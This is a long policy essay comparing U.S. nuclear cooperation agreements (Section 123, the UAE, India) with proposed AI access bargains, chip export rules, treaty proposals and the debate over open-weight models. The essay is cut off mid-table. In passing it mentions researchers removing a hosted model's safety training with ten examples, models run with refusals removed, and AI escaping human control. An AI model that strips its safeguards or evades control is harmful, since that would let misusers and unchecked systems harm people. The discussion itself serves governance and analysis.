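Section 123, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements for a nuclear cooperation agreement. The first two concern "safeguards", which in nuclear law means accounting for material and inspecting it, not a model's refusals or classifiers. The recipient must keep everything the United States supplies under inspection for as long as it has the items, even if the agreement ends. As a condition of continued supply, a country without nuclear weapons must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those in which no American company took part.

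The recipient promises to protect the material physically and not to use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive, for research on one or for any other military purpose. It needs American consent before passing on anything it receives, and before enriching or reprocessing supplied material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but the same plants can produce material for the core of a bomb.

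If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand back the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium made with them.

The ninth requirement covers know-how. If a country uses sensitive American technology to build a plant, all the same conditions apply to the plant and the material it makes. Congress included this requirement because a supplier cannot take back a design.

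The president can exempt a country from any of these terms, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes for it. An agreement without exemptions takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress votes against it.

### The Emirates give up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates signed its agreement with the United States in 2009 and accepted stricter conditions than American law required. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory, even with American consent. If it breaks the promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand back what it supplied. In return, the Emirates could buy reactors that contained American technology. A South Korean group built four at Barakah. They began producing power in 2020 and now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

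The cooperation agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates is the best nuclear example of access in return for restraint, and so far both sides have kept to it. It was also an easy case, because the Emirates had no enrichment plant to close, could buy fuel from several countries and wanted good relations with the United States. Nobody knows whether the Emirates would keep its promise if its government came to want a bomb.

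The Emirates also obtained an equal-treatment clause, which lets them ask to renegotiate if the United States gives better terms to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The United States reportedly reached a broad nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, and the clause may matter if that deal permits enrichment. The first country to accept strict monitoring in an AI bargain would probably want a similar clause, in case a neighbour later gets the same model without that monitoring.

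### India's reactor and the 1974 test

India's first foreign reactor came with much weaker conditions. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. The reactor ran on natural uranium, and India learned to make the fuel itself. India extracted plutonium from the used fuel in its own plant and used it to make the nuclear device it exploded in May 1974.

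India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken any promise. This was hard to refute on the wording alone, because at the time some American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives. Congress closed the gap in 1978 by amending Section 123, which now forbids any nuclear explosive device, whatever the recipient says it is for. To avoid the same problem, an agreement on AI would do better to name the forbidden acts than to rely on a word like "defensive", which a state could apply to a good deal of hacking.

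Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India after the test. India had to finish a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan without Canadian help, so the work took years longer than planned. The cutoff made little difference to CIRUS, which needed nothing more from Canada and ran until 2010.

### The dispute over fuel for Tarapur

The two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, gave the United States much more influence. General Electric built them in the 1960s, and they ran on enriched uranium, which India could not make enough of. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply this fuel for 30 years and India accepted inspections at the site.

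The 1978 law required India to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors if it wanted more American fuel. India refused, arguing that the United States could not change a contract halfway through. In 1980 President Carter approved one more shipment over the objections of the American nuclear regulator, and the Senate narrowly allowed it. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China and Russia later supplied it too.

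Because India needed fuel, the United States got part of what it wanted. Inspectors stayed at Tarapur through every change of supplier, although India had threatened to end the inspections. The used fuel, which contained plutonium, remained in storage for decades because the United States did not consent to reprocessing. But India never opened its other sites to inspectors in exchange for the fuel, and it did not give up its weapons programme. After France took over the fuel supply, the United States had little left to withhold.

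Neither Canada's reactor nor the United States' heavy water was returned. Dismantling a radioactive reactor and shipping it across an ocean against the owner's wishes is hardly practical, and the explosion had used up some of the plutonium. There appears to be no public case of the United States using the right of return that section 123 has required since 1978. The right may still have some value as a deterrent and as a legal ground for stopping other supplies.

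### Fuel, reactors and know-how

Nuclear inspection works because inspectors can count the material. For each site, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find there. If the numbers differ by more than measurement error, some material is missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, so inspectors know roughly how large a loss they have to detect.

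Material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place and nothing is missing from the inventory. Demanding the file back is also pointless, because whoever returns it can keep a copy.

Hosted access resembles reactor fuel supply in that the recipient needs the supplier repeatedly, but a cutoff takes effect sooner. A power reactor is refuelled every year or two, so a country that loses its fuel supplier has months to find another, whereas one that loses a hosted model has to manage without it that same day. This gives the supplier a stronger means of enforcement, but it also gives the recipient more reason to fear a cutoff.

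Chips are more like reactors. They are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count by serial number, but once installed they run for years without the seller's help. The seller can then withhold only spare parts, repairs and the next generation of chips.

| Section 123 term | Hosted model | Supplied chips | Supplied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The host sees requests, if the agreement lets it look | Inspectors can count chips but not easily see what runs on them | Inspectors can visit known copies only |
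| Peaceful use | The host can block some forbidden uses | The seller can refuse military buyers, if it can identify them | Depends on the recipient's word |
| Consent to retransfer | The user has no file to pass on | Works if somebody checks where the chips are | Hard to detect a breach |
| Consent to enrichment and reprocessing | The host can refuse fine-tuning and limit distillation | Little equivalent, unless the licence limits training | The recipient can fine-tune unseen |
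| Continued supply | Strong pressure, within hours | Slow pressure, as chips age | Weak pressure, through new versions |
| Return | Not needed | Possible, but unlikely in practice | Meaningless |

The ninth requirement, on know-how, is worth borrowing. An AI agreement could provide that any model fine-tuned or distilled from a supplied model carries the same conditions as the original. This would settle the legal position, which is currently unclear for distillation. But breaches would be harder to detect and prove than in the nuclear case, because a derived model fits on a few hard drives and its owner can deny where it came from, while an enrichment plant is large enough that a satellite may well spot it.

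### Chips for G42 and Humain

The Commerce Department approved the first large chip sales to the Gulf on 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The buyers were G42, the main AI company in the Emirates, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The large open model Inkling needs eight chips of an older type, so 35,000 of the newer ones could hold more than 4,000 copies of it, and each copy can serve many people at once.

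The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, but its statement doesn't describe the requirements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether G42 has to name its customers, keep Chinese companies out or let American officials count the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls for a clear roadmap for Gulf exports that includes publicising the requirements.

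The United States has been more open about its terms for China, where it allows some sales of less powerful chips. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. The Chinese recipient must also check its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* cites congressional data showing that the government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The two Gulf companies had approval for 70,000 between them.

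Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity in October 2026, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A limit on the number of chips a Saudi company may own is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power Saudi users get, and inspectors would need the list of tenants to find out.

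### From licences to a list of approved names

In July 2026 the United States relaxed the rules for the Emirates but not for Saudi Arabia. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can now receive advanced chips there without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI) with their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations and government contractors are not covered. Anyone else needs a licence or can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides on these applications within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser.

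The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list, and separate American rules against dangerous uses and users still apply. An American export control officer based in the country monitors trade alongside the local authorities. This arrangement is less extensive than the IAEA's, at least in what the two governments have made public.

The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. An expiry date is useful because the supplier can stop deliveries by not renewing the approval, without having to prove a breach.

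The companies can also keep their status by becoming American by that date. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to give US investors majority ownership of G42. Nuclear agreements have no real counterpart to this. Becoming American would bring the recipient under American law, so the supplier's government could use its own courts and regulators instead of asking a foreign state to enforce the terms. Few large states would accept this arrangement for their national AI company.

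The list of approved agencies includes the Emirati Ministry of Defense and armed forces. Section 123 bars the UAE from using American nuclear supplies for any military purpose, but the chip rule gives its military access to chips without a licence. The chip conditions seem meant to keep the technology from China, and they do little to stop an approved government from using AI for weapons or surveillance.

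The change also had political reasons. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran, and the Hindustan Times describes Emirati airstrikes in support of the American war. It also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats see a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status.

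The United States granted a similar favour in nuclear supply in 2008, when it exempted India from the rule requiring inspections at every site, largely because it wanted India as a partner. Congress had to pass legislation for the exemption, after a long public argument, whereas the chip rule for the Emirates took effect on the day the government posted it, with no prior public comment. Other states may reasonably conclude that good relations with the supplier matter more than good safety practice, which is a poor basis for an agreement on restraint.

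### How chip conditions can reach open models

A government that downloads a large open model still needs thousands of chips in a data centre to offer it to its hospitals and tax offices, and the seller of those chips can set terms on how the data centre operates. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that many Western companies already run Chinese open models on American chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

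The United States used this chokepoint in November 2026. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts chip supplies to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

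The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance", which for each chip is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores nearly 16,000. A data centre needs a licence if it provides the restricted companies with more than 12 million in total. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

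Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule puts the burden of proof on the data centre. The chip seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows a licence is necessary. Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. An AI agreement could use a similar presumption, so that a recipient that refused to answer an inspector's questions would lose its next delivery without anyone having to prove what it was hiding.

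The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts renting them to restricted companies needs authorisation for the new use, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Section 123 similarly keeps supplied equipment under its conditions for as long as the recipient holds it.

The authority for this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same office had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress for wider powers. A treaty would remove this doubt between its parties, because the recipient would have agreed to the control.

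The best-known enforcement case is outside the Gulf. In November the government put Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, on a trade blacklist over the alleged diversion of chips to China. Head Topics reports that the authorities had investigated for more than two years. The listing blocks future deliveries but does not switch off the chips Megaspeed already has.

The November rule also repealed an earlier American control on the export of model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). According to Just Security, that control had never been enforced and covered only closed models. The United States now has detailed rules about renting chips abroad but no standing rule specifically for exporting a closed model's weights. It can still act by individual order, as it did against Claude Fable 5 in June.

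### What chip controls miss

The threshold of 750 chips suits the rule's stated purpose of stopping the restricted companies from training advanced models, but it is far too high to stop them from using finished ones. With 750 H200 chips, a customer could run more than 90 copies of Inkling, or 375 of the smaller version, without the data centre needing a licence. The rule adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a customer might also stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected ones.

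A lower threshold would catch more, but the number of ownership checks would rise quickly. At eight chips, the number in a single server, data centres would have to investigate who owns thousands of small firms and university groups. Even that threshold would not catch a criminal with an altered model on a laptop, or a small organisation that bought one server second-hand.

The present rules also depend on who owns the customer rather than what the customer does. The November rule does not restrict a company based in France or Brazil from renting the same chips and running an open model with its refusals removed. The published Gulf terms do not mention which models a data centre may run or which safeguards it must use with them.

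A chip supplier could add such terms, for example by requiring any company that offers a powerful open model from the supplied hardware to run approved classifiers, check its customers and keep logs. This would restore some of a host's safeguards to models that nobody hosts centrally. It could work for a service that the data centre runs itself, but would work less well for a tenant who rents bare machines, because the operator normally sees how much power and time the tenant uses but not which model is running. To learn more, the operator would need approved software on the machines, and the tenant would have to accept the loss of privacy.

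All of this assumes that the recipient has no other source of good chips. Smugglers provide some, and in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro in a smuggling case, according to Head Topics. China also makes its own AI chips. If they become good enough to run large open models cheaply, a country that disliked the American terms could buy Chinese chips instead, much as India turned to France.

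A supplier has more leverage before delivery than after it. By 2024, before the large shipments began, G42 had agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to gain access to American technology. A supplier can keep some of this leverage by delivering in stages and asking for compliance before each one. If it sends everything in the first year, it has little to bargain with in the third.

### Supply guarantees

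A recipient that depends on a foreign supplier has to consider what happens if relations worsen, as India learned at Tarapur and users of Claude Fable 5 learned in June 2026. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the American order and advertised it as access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

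Open weights don't remove every dependence on the supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them. Still, a supplier of hosted access that wants to compete with open models has to convince customers that their access will continue.

Nuclear suppliers have tried two approaches. One is to write the grounds and procedure for stopping into the agreement. Under the agreement the United States and India signed in 2008, either side could withdraw only by giving a year's written notice and stating its reasons. Before cooperation stopped, the two governments had to consult and consider whether the conduct in dispute was a response to a change in security, such as a neighbour's nuclear test. The United States also agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve. If supplies still failed, the United States and India would convene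 other suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent inspection and kept the rest for its military programme. American law still required exports to stop if India tested another bomb, so the guarantee covered political disputes but not a nuclear test, the breach that most worried the United States.

The other approach is a reserve outside the supplier's control. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, such as a political dispute. The country must also have a full inspection agreement in force, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of material. No country is known to have bought from the reserve, so its value as reassurance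 is hard to measure.

An AI agreement could combine the two. It would list the grounds for suspension, such as a confirmed attempt to copy the model or a refusal to admit inspectors, and require notice before any suspension except in an emergency. The supplier would have to maintain access for civilian services such as hospitals while an arbitrator considered the dispute. As a backup, a second supplier could agree to serve any country cut off for a reason not on the list, or a neutral operator could host a copy of the model in a third country.

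Such a reserve would be harder to maintain than the one in Kazakhstan. Uranium keeps for decades, but an excellent model may be mediocre a year later, so the operator would need every new version soon after release. The supplier would have to trust the operator to guard the weights. It would also have to give up the power to cut off a recipient for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The Commerce Department kept that kind of power when it lifted its order on Fable.

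## A proposed AI treaty tested against the availability of open models

Nuclear suppliers had influence because few countries could sell a reactor or its fuel, but an AI supplier has to compete with developers that give their models away. Two treaty proposals from 2025 would handle this problem differently. One would supply a jointly trained model to licensed bodies in member states, while the other would first stop everyone from training stronger models.

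### Licensed bodies in an allied project

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024 and posted it the following July. He describes four institutions that governments could build in stages. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, and an International AI Agency would write common standards and check compliance. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, his version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states the agency found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with leading companies.

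This joint project would supply the model to a licensed body in each member state, either a company or a public agency, which would adapt it and offer access in that country. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that sends fuel to power stations. Just as inspectors check power stations for diverted fuel, the agency would monitor the licensed bodies for copying, onward transfer and dangerous fine-tuning of the model.

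The conditions on secure transfer and copying keep the weights away from thieves and outside governments. Checks on fine-tuning stop a licensed body from turning a general model into a weapons assistant. Rules on training runs, backed by data centre audits, reassure each member that the others aren't secretly building something dangerous. States accept these conditions because they want chips, and Belfield expects that incentive to last because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

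Some of these checks would be hard to carry out. Belfield wants security that could resist a foreign intelligence service, but notes that in 2024 no AI company could reliably stop even a criminal syndicate. Dangerous fine-tuning can also use so little computing power that an inspector who measured only that would miss it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The agency would have to examine the training data and test the altered models, and a busy licensed body might produce hundreds of them.

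Membership is a more basic problem. Belfield excludes China from the joint project because he considers the risk of espionage too high, and he expects the agency to start without China too. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which publish some of the best open models, are Chinese. The project would therefore put its strictest conditions on allies while exempting the companies best able to offer everyone a substitute. American chip controls may slow those companies' next models, but as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

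Belfield assumed that rising costs would leave frontier training to the largest companies and to states, and acknowledged that his scenarios would lose much of their appeal if this proved wrong. The assumption has held up better than what one might infer from it, that only these companies and states would control strong models, because a company that can afford to train one can still release its weights.

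### Limits on development first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address a different danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI much smarter than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

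The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval, and it would monitor them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods.

Access plays a smaller part here than in Belfield's plan. Scher and colleagues mention AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one incentive to join, but they expect states to sign mainly because they fear the technology, with sanctions for those that refuse. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and propose starting with confidence-building measures.

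The draft would also affect open models much more directly, because nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. This would apply whether or not the developer meant to publish the model. Existing copies would remain in use, but open models would no longer catch up by training on more chips.

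Developers could still catch up through better methods, which is why the draft treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as good as gpt-oss-120b within the treaty's computing limit after about a year and a half.

### How far behind are open models?

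In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests from January to September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. Commey reports both figures, but adds that the institute published no breakdown by model for the earlier tests and regards its evidence on long cyber exercises as weaker because it covers only a few simulated networks. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much.

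For the same tests, the institute estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out the attacker's staff and other costs. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. For tasks where repeated attempts help, a weaker open model might therefore become an adequate substitute before any open model matches the closed model's ability.

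Not everyone can run a model as soon as its weights are published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. A small hospital would have to rent that capacity or wait for a smaller version, and so would many criminals. A government with a data centre could start within days, so the delay is shortest for the recipients that a supplier may find hardest to restrain.

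How soon outside developers would catch up during a pause also depends on who joins the agreement. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates concern the best developers outside an agreement rather than open models specifically, but a developer that catches up can also release its model's weights.

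### What a few months are worth

Developers usually consider marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model, but it also applies to terms of access. If a criminal can do the same damage with a freely downloadable model, even a perfect filter on the supplied model would not prevent it.

Suppose the supplier's conditions prevent a share *e* of the misuse that would otherwise cost *r* a month, and an equally able open model arrives after *L* months. From then on, the misusers can switch. The conditions avert a total cost of *e* × *r* × *L*. With illustrative values of 0.8 for *e* and 10 for *r*, they avert 8 a month:

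| Months until an equal open model | Misuse cost averted |
|---|---|
| 4 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 |
| 18 | 144 |

The first two rows use the two ends of the institute's range for cyber tasks. An eighteen-month lag would probably require an agreement that bound the Chinese developers.

The formula also implies that better safeguards can add little when the lag is short. With a four-month lag, raising *e* from 0.8 to a perfect 1 increases the total from 32 to 40. Extending the lag to five months with *e* still at 0.8 has the same effect.

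The conditions can avert more than this if the supplier keeps releasing stronger models. If it releases one every six months, each with a four-month lead over open models, the conditions avert 32 each time, or 192 over three years. But if the supplier agrees to stop training stronger models and open developers do not, the open developers will catch up with its last model, and the conditions on that model will lose most of their value. An agreement that combines access with restraint therefore has to bind open developers too.

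Defenders can also use the delay to make later misuse less harmful. If they repair enough software during the four months to reduce monthly harm from 10 to 8 for the following two years, they prevent another 48 units of harm, more than the conditions prevented directly.

But some users will switch early, which lowers the figure. If half the misuse would move at once to a slightly weaker open model and do the same damage, the figure falls from 32 to 16. For some tasks the lag may already be zero, as Anthropic claimed when it found that Kimi K2.7 could detect the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable.

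Assuming a steady monthly rate of harm works reasonably well for fraud but poorly for a pandemic. A condition that prevented one catastrophic attack in its four months would have been worth far more than 32. Nobody can estimate *r* well for such an event, so the formula is better for comparing delays than for deciding whether a delay is worthwhile.

### Who has to wait?

The calculation treats all misusers alike and leaves out the people who would use the model for defence. Commey separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers and small organisations, many of whom do not have the sophisticated adversaries' other ways to get access.

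If the supplier withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. Commey assumes that a group without a substitute finds one at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance that it has one after *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). Publishing the model helps a group only if it would otherwise still lack a substitute, so on average publication adds *q* × exp(−λ*t*), where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group.

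In Commey's illustrative case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait on average about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it adds 39% of its full value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Withholding the model would therefore hold back defenders more than the adversaries whom the restriction was mainly meant to stop.

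But opportunistic attackers may have almost no alternative, so publication could give them nearly the full benefit. The result for sophisticated adversaries can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries slowly, with rates of 1.5 and 0.2, publication adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Knowing how quickly each group finds substitutes isn't enough to decide whether to publish, because a small gain for an attacker may do more harm than a large gain for a defender prevents.

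Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with very few safeguards. In the illustrative case, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent controlled access comes third. The best period of early access is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against taking that as advice because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

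Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the model's inputs. Publication with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with very few safeguards in 6.8%. The share in which controlled access did best rose from 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% of those with the most.

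Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the arguments work, not from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Wider ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders need to find a substitute. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although real attackers may get by with a partly adequate one.

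Two assumptions in the illustrative case count heavily against controlled access: that it reaches, in effect, less than a fifth as many defenders as publication does, and that it brings less than a quarter of the general benefit. These may be accurate for a programme like Project Glasswing in its first months. But a treaty that gave hospitals, utilities and ministries in dozens of countries hosted access could reach many more defenders, so the results are a better argument against slow vetting than against a broad treaty.

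### Giving defenders a head start

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey derives the chance of this as μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years.

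An open rival can end the period as effectively as the supplier's own release. With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average to deploy protection. Their chance of finishing first is about 50% if the open model arrives after four months, 63% after seven, and 72% after eighteen. A longer delay hardly helps, because by then the adversaries have probably found another route.

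Faster deployment helps more than longer exclusivity. If defenders worked twice as fast, they would have the same 72% chance with only four months of exclusivity. An agreement might gain more by paying for engineers to test and install repairs than by trying to keep the model exclusive for another year. Exclusivity achieves very little if defenders are slow and adversaries quick. In one of Commey's examples, a full year gives defenders only an 11% chance.

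### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on open models can undermine the safety they are meant to protect. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so if they can't download one, they have to rely on foreign providers. Gomes expects some users to turn to unauthorised tools and others to suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do.

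Some evidence suggests that people look for ways around controls. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. But chip smuggling and employees' use of forbidden tools are only weak evidence of what a government would do if it were refused a model. A supplier may also accept losing some users if many remain and the alternative is much worse.

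Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives". He accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more activity where inspectors can see it, which is roughly what a bargain would offer. His argument therefore supports generous access to hosted models almost as much as it supports open weights. It would count against a treaty that restricted open models first and promised access later.

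Gomes prefers to let weights circulate and put the controls in the hardware, for instance with chips that prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. This could restore some control over open models in large data centres, though he lists old hardware, the scale of the checks and civil liberties as problems to solve.

He also cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud services, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. For many governments, computing power may be scarcer than models. A recipient that can download Kimi K3 but has nowhere to run it would still value a supplier that provided the machines, so hosted access could remain attractive after an equally capable open model appeared.

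### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The American dispute over open models intensified in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost and prompted an industry campaign. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation.

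On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the text of the letter. Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not.

The letter argues on security grounds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and says that open weights let many more people look for faults. Fable's suspension and Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during its investigation lend some support to this argument.

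The comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because a programmer who reads source code can often find and correct a flaw, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The signatories also have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many of the people who run open models.

Amodei replied in an essay that Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and said that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He objected to the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine programme would take years even in the best case.

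Anthropic competes with open models, which gives it a reason to emphasise their risks. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the largest companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors. Still, the biology example doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Defenders can sometimes install a software patch in hours, but they can't vaccinate a population that fast. The balance between attack and defence probably differs in the two fields, so a treaty would have good reason to set stricter terms for biological than for cyber abilities.

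Amodei, by contrast, mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. No condition on access to an American model would prevent that. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against large-scale distillation.

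Amodei proposes mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to address misuse and models that escape human control. He says the tests would need to be global to work and that China might agree, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. This proposal is narrower than Belfield's treaty and requires much less trust. The parties would only have to agree on which tests to run before release and what to do with a model that failed.

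### Could governments keep a dangerous model closed?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches at Georgetown University, notes that the voluntary American review of new models apparently leaves out open ones. He argues that the review should include them and that the government should ban any model that fails. He rejects the objection that only criminals would then have the model. He replies that most users depend on platforms like Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, which a government can regulate, and that a ban would drive the model into places that ordinary users avoid.

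That is probably right about ordinary users, but it is less persuasive about a foreign security service or a criminal group that downloaded the weights before the ban. MacCarthy recognises that American law does not reach offshore companies and data centres, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any AI model in the United States. He thinks exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate.

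Access to the American market could be a useful incentive for Chinese developers that want foreign customers, but it would matter less to those that publish for prestige or with their government's encouragement. In either case, the test would have to come before publication.

### What a substitute changes for the recipient state

Filters, customer checks and repairs protect mainly against private misuse, so they become less valuable as open models catch up. Other conditions are meant to restrain the recipient government, and some of those also weaken when it can use an open model instead.

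| Condition | Whom it mainly restrains | Effect of an equally able open model |
|---|---|---|
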